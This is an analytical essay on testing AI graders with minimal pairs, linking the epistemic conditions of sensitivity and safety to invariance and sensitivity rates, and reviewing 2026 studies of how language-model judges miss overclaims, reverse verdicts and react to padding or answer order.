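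Collin suggests considering ways the world might be, for all the person can tell, instead of ways it might have been. A pupil who hasn't done the multiplication can't rule out that the product is 418, even though it could not have been 418. We could then ask what a grader would do in the cases that its user can't yet rule out. This avoids imagining that arithmetic is different, but two users who have ruled out different possibilities may have to judge the same verdict differently.

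### A different response and a different question

Entering 13 × 15 is a simpler way to expose the stuck calculator. It will still show 182, which reveals the fault without any need to consider an impossible world. A grader can be tested the same way, because "this response answers the question correctly" could have been false in two ways. The solver could have answered 418 to 17 × 24, or the question could have been 17 × 25, in which case 408 would have been wrong and 425 right.

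Melchior separates checking who cleaned the kitchen from checking what Peter cleaned. A grader likewise has two tasks: distinguishing 408 from other answers to the question, and distinguishing the question from others that 408 doesn't answer.

One more grader illustrates how a correct verdict can meet either the sensitivity or the safety condition without meeting the other. The number-matching grader checks that the response multiplies the numbers in the question, but ignores the results. It accepts the original response because the working shown multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4. All four graders below accept 408 as the answer to 17 × 24.

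| Grader | 418 as the answer to 17 × 24 | 408 as the answer to 17 × 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing | rejects | rejects |
| House-number | rejects | accepts |
| Number-matching | accepts | rejects |
| Layout | accepts | accepts |

The table shows that the house-number grader doesn't use the question, because it gives the same verdict on 408 whatever the question is. Testing it on wrong answers to 17 × 24 would never have shown this, because it rejects them all. The number-matching grader does use the question, but its verdict doesn't depend on the final answer. It rejects 408 as the answer to 17 × 25 because the working uses 24 instead of 25, without calculating that the right answer is 425.

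A test with many questions would soon expose the house-number grader, because the grader would reject nearly every correct answer. A grader that had memorised the whole answer key would be harder to catch. It would mark every question on the test perfectly, but if someone changed 24 to 25 in a question and the grader still matched it to the memorised answer, 408, it would wrongly accept 408. A language model whose training data included a popular test could behave like this.

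Passing both changes doesn't show that a grader multiplies. A grader that casts out nines rejects 418 for the original question and 408 for the new one, but it accepts 480.

Solvers do misread questions, so changing the question is less artificial than it may look. A pupil who reads 25 as 24 and multiplies correctly will answer 408 to 17 × 25. If pupils often do this, the house-number grader could easily accept a wrong answer on any test that includes both 17 × 24 and 17 × 25.

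The criterion can also change. If the answer must be rounded to the nearest ten, 408 is wrong and 410 is right. A program that sorts a list from smallest to largest is correct under one specification but wrong under another that requires the reverse order. A grader that accepts the program under both has ignored the specification, even if it catches every bug in programs written for the first. Researchers have tested real graders by changing responses and by changing criteria.

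### How much depends on the wording

With these repairs, the house-number grader's single acceptance of 408 gets different results depending on how we put the claim.

| Claim or repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "17 × 24 = 408", possible worlds only | sensitive and safe, as any true verdict would be |
| "The response to 17 × 24 is correct" | sensitive and safe |
| "The response answers the question set", where the question could easily have been 17 × 25 | unsafe |
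| "17 × 24 = 408", with impossible worlds | insensitive |

Each wording makes a different claim, and someone can know one without knowing another. This partly answers a critic who might say that we choose the wording that gives the result we already wanted. Wording also matters in the fake barn case, where Sosa's version of safety counts "that is a barn" as safe but not "there is a barn in the field".

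Hirvelä answers that the person's purpose determines which question matters. He imagines Sofia pointing at a real apple in a bowl where all the other fruits are plastic. If she wants to know what is in the bowl, she could easily have been wrong, so she doesn't know that it is an apple. If she only wants to know whether the bowl contains any apples, she could not easily have been wrong. Hirvelä says we would need to fill in many details to make that her question (for example, she can't be about to make a fruit salad), but once we do, it is plausible that she knows.

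Narrowing the question doesn't help the house-number grader in the same way. Even if its user cares only about 17 × 24, it is hard to believe the grader has found out that 408 is right. Sofia can recognise apples, whereas the grader got its number from an address. So the defender again needs to add something to safety, either a competence requirement or Melchior's impossible worlds.

Someone choosing a grader may only need to consider what it will be used for. If every response will be an answer to 17 × 24, she can rely on the house-number grader because it will make no mistakes. If she expects other questions, or pupils who misread this one, she needs to test the grader by varying the question as well as the response before she trusts it.

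## How paired answers measure sensitivity and safety

The surest way to find out whether a grader would reject a wrong answer is to give it one. But if the wrong answer is also shorter or untidier than the right one, the grader may reject it for that reason instead. A minimal pair avoids this problem by using two responses alike in length, style and layout, one correct and one wrong, such as the two tidy solutions ending in 408 and 418. If a grader accepts 408 and rejects 418, tidiness can't explain the difference.

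### Building a pair

To build a pair, a tester takes a correct response and makes one correctness-changing edit, which is a small edit that changes the correct verdict. Someone then has to confirm that the correct verdict did change. A calculator is enough to check an answer to 17 × 24, but checking a summary or an informal argument usually takes people.

The method is older than language-model judges. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment, keeping each review coherent and changing only what was necessary. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, urged test-set builders to write small variations on their own items, usually ones that change the right answer. One item pairs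 a photograph of two chow dogs face to face with an accurate caption, and the variations change "chow dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three". The writers worked without consulting a model, because someone who watches a model fail tends to write items aimed at that model's quirks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of test for models that classify text. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city named in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and checks for a particular effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make a model rate it as more positive.

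Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied both ideas to graders. Their graders had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The original sentences were sound, and the edits made them overclaim, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may". The procedure had four stages:

1. A model from one family wrote the edit, keeping the length within 10% of the original.
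2. A model from a second family checked that the facts and the style were unchanged and that only the intended feature was different.
3. Three people, working separately, read both sentences in random order alongside the evidence. Without knowing which was the edit, they decided which sentence overclaimed, if either did.
4. Models from other families graded the sentences.

The researchers dropped any type of edit on which the three people agreed less than 75% of the time. They also dropped individual pairs if the majority didn't find the intended change.

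The third stage removed 42 of the 288 edits meant to produce an overclaim, leaving the 246 that a majority of readers confirmed. The least successful type of edit restated a single observation as a standing property, and the majority confirmed only 26 of those 45. If the other 19 had stayed in, the test would have penalised graders for giving the same verdict on two sentences that readers thought made the same claim.

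Correctness-preserving edits, which change the wording, format or order but not the correct verdict, need the same confirmation. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of the three readers found a changed claim in about two thirds. Some of the padding the first model added, such as "as is well known", asserted something the evidence didn't support. An automatic filter for such phrases cut the share of changed claims to about a tenth, but one reader still thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that lengthen a sentence, so their test covers changes of format, style and clause order but not length.

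In an earlier version of the procedure, a model had to confirm that each edit made the claim stronger. It rejected all 12 edits that removed a hedge or otherwise raised the level of commitment, each time identifying the change but calling it unimportant. Using a model to confirm edits would be cheaper, but the test would then contain only errors that a model already detects.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the effect on pairs of sentences where one is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and in 19 of them no majority supported the intended label. Three language models, asked to choose the better sentence in each pair, agreed with the human majority about 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But the models caught only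 9 to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%. An accept-all grader, which approves every label, would also be right about 95% of the time. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and on a larger French set the models came closer to a single person, catching 38 to 46% against 50%.

The checkers also raised false alarms. Ten small open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that people supported but the main model checker flagged than on pairs it passed. Deleting everything it flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Grammar is a different task from grading, but there is reason to expect the same pattern in both, because a model that checks the pairs may make the same mistakes as the models that grade them.

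The effect of the choice of model that writes the pairs is harder to determine. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand correct answers into short explanations and write flawed counterparts, each with one of four kinds of planted error. GPT-4o was also one of the seven judges they tested, but it came sixth, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from having written the pairs. When they repeated part of the work with a different generator, the judges' scores changed but their order stayed much the same on most of the measures compared. Scores on generated pairs therefore depend partly on the generator, and comparisons between graders are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

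### Two rates and their limits

Chen and colleagues define a grader's performance by two rates. Let *J*(*x*) be the grader's verdict on a response *x*, and let *Tx* be the response after an edit *T*. Then

*S* = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], where *T* is a correctness-preserving edit,

*R* = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], where *T* is a correctness-changing edit.

They call *S* invariance and *R* construct sensitivity, where the construct is whatever the grader is supposed to assess. *R* is different from both *r*, the share of wrong responses that a grader rejects, and Nozick's condition. A perfect grader has *S* = *R* = 1.

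Whether an edit preserves correctness depends on the criterion, not the size of the edit. Rewriting a whole paragraph in a formal style doesn't affect its correctness if the criterion is accuracy, but may if the criterion is tone. Changing "some" to "all" is a tiny edit that can make a true sentence false.

The first result is that neither rate limits the other, since a possible grader exists for every pair of values of *S* and *R* between 0 and 1. The proof uses a grader that repeats its original verdict with probability *s* after a correctness-preserving edit and reverses it with probability *r* after a correctness-changing one. Since the two rules apply to different edits, we can set *s* and *r* independently. This grader is unusual because it must be able to tell which responses were edited and how. The proof shows that good results on invariance guarantee nothing about *R*, but it doesn't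 show whether the two rates are correlated in the graders that people actually use.

A grader that gives the same verdict on everything, like the accept-all grader, has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. A grader that reverses its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. The average of the two rates is 0.5 for both graders. It is also 0.5 for a grader that tosses a fair coin for every response, because its verdict changes half the time whatever the edit. Chen and colleagues therefore report both rates and do not interpret *R* when *S* falls below a floor set in advance.

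A low *S* doesn't always mean that a grader's acceptances are faulty. Consider the grader that accepts only exact copies of a model answer, and suppose the original response is that model answer. The grader accepts the original and rejects every edited version, right or wrong, so it has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1, the same scores as the grader that reverses its verdict after any edit. But if the model answer is right, the exact-copy grader's acceptances are sensitive and safe, though they lack adherence.

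The better reason to insist on *S* is that it works as a control. Editing can leave traces, such as a sentence that no longer quite fits the one before it. A grader that penalises these traces will reject the incorrect member of many pairs without noticing any error, and it would miss the same errors in a solver's own work, which has no such traces. If the grader also rejects many correct responses after harmless edits, it may be penalising the traces.

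When a grader gives scores, moving the cut-off for acceptance changes both rates. Suppose grader A can reach *S* = 0.90 with *R* = 0.10 at one cut-off, or *S* = 0.10 with *R* = 0.90 at another. At the same two values of *R*, grader B reaches *S* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.15, and its *S* is also higher than A's at every value of *R* in between, so B is the better grader. But if A runs at its second cut-off and B at its first, A looks far better on *R*, with 0.90 against B's 0.10.

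Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking every grader for a score and applying the cut-offs themselves. They then compare values of *R* only at cut-offs where *S* is at least 0.90. The match is approximate because each grader in their study had only two to nine usable cut-offs.

### From changed verdicts to correct ones

*R* is a poor measure of whether correct acceptances are sensitive because it counts every change of verdict, including changes in the wrong direction. Suppose two graders each judge 100 pairs of sentences like those in Chen and colleagues' study. One reads the evidence fairly well. The other tends to reward confident wording, so it often prefers the overclaiming sentence.

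| Verdicts on the two members of a pair | Evidence-reading grader | Confidence-rewarding grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the correct one, rejects the wrong one | 45 | 15 |
| Accepts both | 15 | 45 |
| Rejects both | 35 | 5 |
| Rejects the correct one, accepts the wrong one | 5 | 35 |

Each grader changes its verdict in 50 pairs, so both have *R* = 0.5. To measure the sensitivity of correct acceptances, we should look only at the pairs where the grader accepted the correct member and ask how often it rejected the wrong one. If *x* is the correct member and *x*′ its wrong counterpart, the rate we want is

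Pr[*J*(*x*′) = reject | *J*(*x*) = accept],

where the bar means "given that". Both graders accepted 60 correct sentences. The evidence-reading grader rejected the wrong counterpart in 45 of those pairs, or 75%, and the confidence-rewarding grader in 15, or 25%. This rate equals *R* only when the grader accepts every correct member, or in special cases where the differences cancel out.

For correct rejections, sensitivity is the share of rejected sentences whose correct counterpart the grader accepted. The evidence-reading grader correctly rejected 80 sentences and accepted the correct counterpart of 45, or 56%. The confidence-rewarding grader correctly rejected 20 and accepted the correct counterpart of 15, or 75%. The evidence-reading grader's correct rejections are therefore less sensitive than the other grader's, even though its correct acceptances are more sensitive.

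The conditional rate resembles Roush's probabilistic version of sensitivity, which for a grader requires a high *r*, taken over all wrong responses. The paired rate counts only pairs in which the grader accepted the correct response, which can make a large difference. Suppose a grader accepts everything on algebra and rejects everything on geometry, and a test has equal numbers of pairs on each. The grader rejects half of the wrong responses, so *r* is 0.5. But it never rejects the wrong counterpart of a correct response it has accepted, so the paired rate is 0, which is the right figure for its acceptances.

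*Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* raises a technical problem for Roush's version. Events with probability zero are common in statistics, and on the usual definition, a probability given such an event is undefined. If a solver never gets 17 × 24 wrong, *r* has no value for its answers to that question. A tester can still write a wrong counterpart and see how the grader judges it, but the result describes a response that this solver would never have produced.

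An unchanged verdict can be wrong both times, and *S* still counts it in the grader's favour. Li and colleagues count a grader as robust on an item only if it is right both before and after the change of style, length or order, because they consider a consistently wrong grader no more useful than an erratic one. Adherence is the share of correctly accepted responses that the grader still accepts after an edit that preserves correctness. If a grader accepts 80 of 100 correct responses and still accepts 72 of those 80 after an edit, it scores 72% on Li and colleagues' criterion and 90% on adherence.

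Li and colleagues' judges saw both answers at once and chose the better one. Reversing the order of the answers tests such a judge's sensitivity, because the claim "the first answer is the correct one" then becomes false. A judge that always picks the first answer fails this test. But choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone. A judge that sees 408 next to 418 can find the line where the two solutions diverge and check only that line, so choosing correctly doesn't establish that it would have rejected 418 if it had seen only that answer.

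### The same grader with different solvers

Safety depends on how many nearby responses are wrong, and a set of pairs can't measure that. Suppose a solver could easily have submitted any of 100 responses, of which 95 are correct and 5 are wrong. A grader that accepts all the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones rejects only 40% of the wrong responses, yet 95 of its 98 acceptances, or 97%, are right.

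If a weaker solver has 50 correct and 50 wrong responses nearby, and the grader's error rates stay the same, the grader accepts all 50 correct responses and 30 of the wrong ones. It still rejects 40% of the wrong responses, but only 50 of its 80 acceptances, or 62.5%, are right.

In the notation of the accuracy formula, with *b* for the base rate and *a* for the share of correct responses accepted,

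share of acceptances that are right = *ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

The rejection rate *r* doesn't depend on *b*, but the share of right acceptances does. Minimal pairs always have a base rate of 50%, because each pair contains one correct response and one wrong one. On a paired test, this grader would therefore be right in 62.5% of its acceptances, whichever solver it graded. To estimate the figure for the stronger solver, a user has to take *a* and *r* from the test, measure separately how often that solver is wrong, and put all three into the formula. The estimate is good only if the wrong responses in the test resemble the solver's own.

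Whether 97% is enough for safety depends on the version of the condition. The grader accepts 3 wrong responses that could easily have been submitted, so its acceptances are unsafe if safety allows no error in any nearby case. They may be safe if truth in nearly all nearby cases is enough, though Pritchard's later version also requires that none of the 3 errors be among the very closest cases.

### Close in wording and close in possibility

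Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of items within some small distance of the original, and they leave it to experts to judge what counts as small. That distance is between texts, whereas sensitivity and safety depend on how little would have had to be different for the solver to submit something else. A response can be worded much like the original even if the solver would have submitted it only in very different circumstances, and the reverse is also possible.

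For example, the grader that casts out nines rejects 25 of the 26 three-digit numbers that differ from 408 in one digit, missing only 498. A tester who builds pairs by changing single digits will therefore find that it catches 96% of errors. But the grader accepts every rearrangement of the digits. If the solver's usual mistake is to swap digits, the grader misses those mistakes, and the tester has measured its response to errors that hardly ever happen.

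Conversely, the layout grader can give a sensitive verdict and still fail a minimal pair. The careful pupils' rare mistakes look messy, so if one of them had got 17 × 24 wrong, the grader would have rejected the page. Its acceptance of a tidy 408 is therefore both sensitive and safe in this class. But it also accepts a tidy 418, which differs only by one digit in the final line, so it fails the minimal pair.

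A wrong counterpart tests sensitivity only if it is the closest way for the response to have been wrong, and it tests safety only if it could easily have occurred. Making the smallest edit guarantees neither, and often doesn't determine a single counterpart. When Kaushik and colleagues had two people edit the same film review, the places they edited overlapped by only about 26% on average. The overlap was about 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

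People who write edits may also rely on a few simple patterns. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that such edits will change only some of the features that determine the right label. A large set of pairs may therefore test only two or three of the ways a grader can be wrong.

One remedy is for the tester to have the solver answer the question 50 times, record which errors occur and how often, and insert those errors into a correct response. The wrong counterpart then contains a realistic error but still matches the original in length and layout. Using the solver's wrong answers unchanged would be simpler and closer to what would really have happened, but they may differ from the correct ones in many ways besides the error.

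Holding the layout fixed makes a paired test more demanding than Nozick's condition, as the careful pupils show. I think this is usually good. The layout grader's acceptances are sensitive only while wrong answers look messy, and training a solver against the grader rewards tidy wrong answers. A grader that passes well-chosen pairs doesn't depend on messiness to detect mistakes.

Edits that keep a solution correct test adherence and safety in the wide sense. If a grader accepts 408 but rejects the same solution with its steps in another order, and the solver could easily have used that order, then the grader's acceptance lacks adherence and its method is unsafe in the wide sense. The acceptance of 408 may still be safe in the narrow sense.

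Testers can also make the same edits to wrong responses. Suppose a grader rejects an untidy response with the wrong answer 418, and a tester tidies it without correcting the answer. If the grader now accepts it, the grader's acceptances are unsafe wherever solvers could easily produce tidy wrong responses. Similarly, Li and colleagues pad the flawed answer to about twice its length and check whether judges start to prefer it.

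### From many pairs to one verdict

A paired test produces a rate, but the conditions on knowledge apply to a single verdict. Chen and colleagues note that *S* and *R* depend on the set of responses and the set of edits as well as the grader, so the same grader can have different rates on other responses or edits. They also note that the items that pass their checks aren't a sample of what a grader is given in use.

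Suppose a grader rejects the wrong counterpart in 90% of arithmetic pairs, 98% of pairs with short solutions and 60% of pairs where the error is a swap of digits. It has just accepted a short solution ending in 408 from a solver who often swaps digits. All three rates apply, but they support very different conclusions. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't determine which one to use. A narrower class is usually more relevant but contains fewer pairs, and the narrowest contains only the response in question.

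A grader can get a perfect score on a test and still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A grader that rejects the wrong counterpart in all 300 pairs could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, since a grader with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

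For the sensitivity of acceptances, *n* should include only pairs whose correct response the grader accepted. If the grader accepted 240 of 300 correct responses and rejected the incorrect response in each of those 240 pairs, the limit is 3/240, or 1.25%.

The trials also have to be independent. Edits of the same sentence share its content, so Chen and colleagues, who made several edits to many of their sentences, treat the sentence as the unit when they estimate uncertainty. If 300 passes come from 60 responses with five edits each, and the grader tends to pass or fail all five together, the limit is closer to 3/60, or 5%, than to 3/300, or 1%.

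Failures are more informative than passes. According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model goes wrong near an item but not that it doesn't, because nobody can write out every nearby item. If safety allows no error in any nearby case, one accepted wrong response that could easily have occurred refutes safety, while no number of passes proves it.

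A high rejection rate also leaves open whether a particular acceptance is sensitive. Suppose a teacher reasons that the grader rejects 99% of wrong counterparts, so it would have rejected a wrong version of this response too. Her conclusion is probably true, but she would have drawn it from the same test results even if this acceptance had been one of the exceptions. In Melchior's terms, she has checked only how often the grader's acceptances are sensitive. Her belief about the grader rests on a track record, like Ernie's belief about his rubbish.

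She can check this one by building a pair from the response itself. She changes 408 to 480, or to whatever else this solver could most easily have written, and gives the altered response to the same grader. If the grader's verdicts are partly random, she has to repeat this several times and can only estimate a probability. Otherwise, she needs just one trial for each likely mistake to see what the grader would have done. She no longer needs to choose a reference class for the grader's error rate, but she still has to know which mistakes this solver could easily have made.

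## What the paired tests have found

Language-model graders are much more reliable at keeping their verdicts after harmless edits than at changing them after edits that make a response wrong. The evidence comes from tests on scientific sentences, medical advice, exam answers and formal proofs. The graders tested ranged from models with under a billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

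### Overclaims that graders miss

Chen and colleagues compared seven models on their scientific sentences. They used cut-offs at which each grader's *S*, its rate of keeping a verdict after a harmless edit, was at least 0.90. *S* averaged 0.945. *R*, the rate of changing a verdict after an edit that introduced an overclaim, averaged 0.319, so the graders kept their verdicts after about 68% of the edits that should have changed them.

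The last two columns of the table separate edits that widened a claim (such as changing one river basin to all basins) from edits that strengthened it (such as deleting "may").

| Grader | *S* | *R* | *R*, widened claims | *R*, strengthened claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
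| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Most of these are among their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best but still kept its verdict after 44% of the overclaiming edits. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 91% of them, yet it would have ranked above Haiku on a test with only harmless edits.

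*R* also counts changes in the wrong direction, so it gives only an upper limit on how sensitive the correct acceptances were. If a grader with an *R* of 0.319 accepted every original sentence, it rejected the overclaiming version of at most 32% of them. If it accepted only half of the originals, the limit is 64%.

Randomness could also have inflated *R*, but it can't account for most of Haiku's 56%. When Haiku scored the same item twice, the scores matched only 41% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. But a small change in score doesn't always cross the cut-off, and Haiku changed its verdict after only 8% of the harmless edits.

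All seven graders detected widened claims more often than strengthened ones, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The graders also scored longer sentences slightly higher, but this doesn't explain the difference. Widening usually lengthened a sentence and strengthening usually shortened it, so a preference for length would have made widened claims harder to catch.

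Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted that graders would miss strengthened claims because deleting a hedge leaves no word to object to. The results for individual types of edit only partly fit this prediction. Graders detected removed hedges least often, at a rate of 0.210. But removing the conditions under which an effect was observed also leaves no word to object to, and graders detected this at a rate of 0.379, higher than for two of the four kinds of widening. The amount of missing text may also matter, since removing a condition changed a sentence's length by a median of 13%, compared with 4% for removing a hedge. Chen and colleagues later tried a different grouping of the same seven types of edit, which fit the differences in detection slightly better than their original grouping.

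### Verdicts that change the wrong way

A grader can often give two responses different verdicts and still be poor at telling which one meets a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, they picked a criterion and had a small model, Mistral-7B, write one response that met it and one that violated it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the two responses separately. The 493 usable pairs divided as follows:

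| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the response that meets the criterion, rejects the other | 186 | 37.7% |
| Accepts both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Rejects both | 112 | 22.7% |
| Rejects the response that meets the criterion, accepts the other | 88 | 17.8% |

The grader gave the two responses different verdicts in 274 pairs (56%), almost exactly Haiku's *R* on scientific sentences. But in nearly a third of those pairs, it gave each response the verdict the other should have received.

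The grader accepted 293 of the responses that met their criterion and rejected the violating counterparts of 186 of them, so the conditional rate described in the previous section was 63%. When it wrongly rejected the response that met the criterion, it rejected the violating one 56% of the time. A correct acceptance was therefore very weak evidence that the grader would have caught the violation. Tossing a coin for each response would have made both figures about 50%.

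These results come from one weak grader, and the pairs are less closely matched than Chen and colleagues'. Mistral-7B wrote each response from scratch, so the two responses in a pair could differ in length and style as well as in whether they met the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may have contributed to the failures.

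### Choosing between two answers

Graders do much better when they see a right and a wrong answer together and only have to choose between them. Li and colleagues tested 523 pairs for each of four types of error planted in the wrong answer: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim and a missing condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 97% of the pairs with an invented fact and 99% of those with reversed logic or an overclaim.

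Both Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose correctly in 99% of Li and colleagues' overclaim pairs, but changed its verdict after only 56% of Chen and colleagues' overclaiming edits. Seeing both answers at once probably helped in the first test, but the errors also differed. Li and colleagues' generator turned qualified statements into absolute ones, while Chen and colleagues kept each edit within one sentence and close to its original length. A grader that sees one response at a time will probably produce results closer to the lower figure.

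The graders' ranking on missing conditions was nearly the reverse of their ranking on invented facts. Sonnet chose correctly in 86% of the missing-condition pairs, the lowest figure of the seven graders, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest grader overall, chose correctly in 95%. Someone choosing a grader for legal or medical answers, where a missing exception can matter more than a wrong date, would miss this difference by looking only at overall accuracy.

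On a harder set, Sonnet's score for missing conditions fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For this set, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each right answer and one or two true statements to each wrong one. Sonnet may have given too much weight to these additions and too little to the missing condition. But the set had only 30 pairs of this kind, and the intended label is right only if the missing condition is worse than the added flaw. Llama-3.3-70B (57%) and GPT-4o-mini (52%) scored highest, but with so few pairs, neither is clearly better than guessing.

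Formal proofs remove doubts about the label. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, paired correct Lean proofs with incorrect ones in 250 pairs, using five ways of producing the error:

- a single small change, such as using the wrong one of two similar assumptions;
- comments that defend a faulty proof;
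- Python code in place of the proof;
- a typical mistake of proof-writing models;
- a long, elaborate argument that fails.

Apart from the Python answers, which aren't written in Lean, Lean rejected every incorrect proof. Only the first method produces minimal pairs, because the others can greatly change length and style.

The test evaluates graders in two ways. In one, the grader scores each proof separately and passes if the correct proof gets the higher score. In the other, the grader is given both proofs together, once in each order, and passes only if it picks the correct one both times.

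| Grader | Higher score for the correct proof | Correct choice in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

Guessing would produce a lower pass rate in the last column than in the other, so the lower figures there don't show that comparing proofs is harder than scoring them. In the last column, a grader must choose correctly in both orders to pass a pair, so random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs and always choosing the first proof would pass none. In the other column, guessing would pass about 50%, but a tie counts as a failure, so a grader that gives most proofs the same score can pass far fewer.

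A grader can also score the correct proof higher without accepting it and rejecting the incorrect one. A grader that gives the correct proof 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8 passes the test, but it accepts both if its cut-off is 0.5. A single cut-off can separate a pair only if the correct proof has the higher score, so Opus could have accepted the correct proof and rejected the incorrect one in at most 70.1% of pairs.

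The last two models in the table specialise in writing Lean proofs. Ulusan and colleagues attribute these models' poor results to their training, which taught them to produce correct proofs but not to detect errors. Opus may have had an advantage because they used it to write the errors, though GPT-4o didn't seem to benefit from the same role in Li and colleagues' test.

### Right in both versions

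Li and colleagues count a grader as robust only if it is right in both versions, and reversing the order of the two answers shows how much this requirement matters.

| Grader | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
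| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o-mini made the same choice in both orders about 81% of the time, but about a quarter of those consistent choices were wrong. Sonnet seldom chose wrongly, so its rate of consistent choices was close to its rate of choices that were both consistent and correct. Consistency therefore overstates the reliability of weak graders most, and they are the ones a user most needs to identify.

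Changes in length misled the graders more often than changes in style. When GPT-4o rewrote the answers in a more polished style, the graders were right on both the plain and the polished versions in 83 to 96% of cases. When it padded the wrong answer, they were right on both versions in 51 to 93% of cases, and GPT-4o itself was right in only 62%. Because the right answer was never padded, a grader that preferred short answers would have passed this test regardless of what the answers said, so a good result shows only that the grader doesn't favour long answers. To rule out a preference in either direction, a tester would have to pad the right answer in half of the pairs.

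Graders do worse when someone deliberately looks for their weaknesses. JudgeBench is a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively right, and JudgeBench-Pro is a companion set with features added to mislead graders. Haiku picked the right answer in both orders on 66% of JudgeBench pairs but only about 16% of JudgeBench-Pro pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87% to about 71%. Haiku's acceptances might be safe with ordinary solvers but unsafe with a solver whose training has pushed it towards such features.

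### Changing the criterion

A grader should also change its verdict when the criterion changes but the response doesn't. Bagaria and colleagues took 1,000 conversations with responses by two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of a criterion for each. Qwen2.5-7B then graded the same response against both versions of the criterion. Its verdict changed as intended for 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the LLaMA responses.

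Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were rejections. For Gemma, the grader judged that 824 responses failed both the criterion and its reverse, and that only eight met both. The grader may reject by default, largely regardless of the criterion, but some of these double rejections may be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend emergency care, and the reversed version requires it to advise against it. A response that doesn't mention emergency care fails both. The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one, for example "does not recommend emergency care". Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but the more of them that are opposites rather than negations, the weaker the low figures are as evidence against the grader.

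They also found that the wording of a criterion partly predicts the verdict. They trained a classifier on criteria and the grader's verdicts without ever showing it a response. On criteria it hadn't seen, it predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on acceptances and rejections, so always guessing the commoner verdict scores 50%.)

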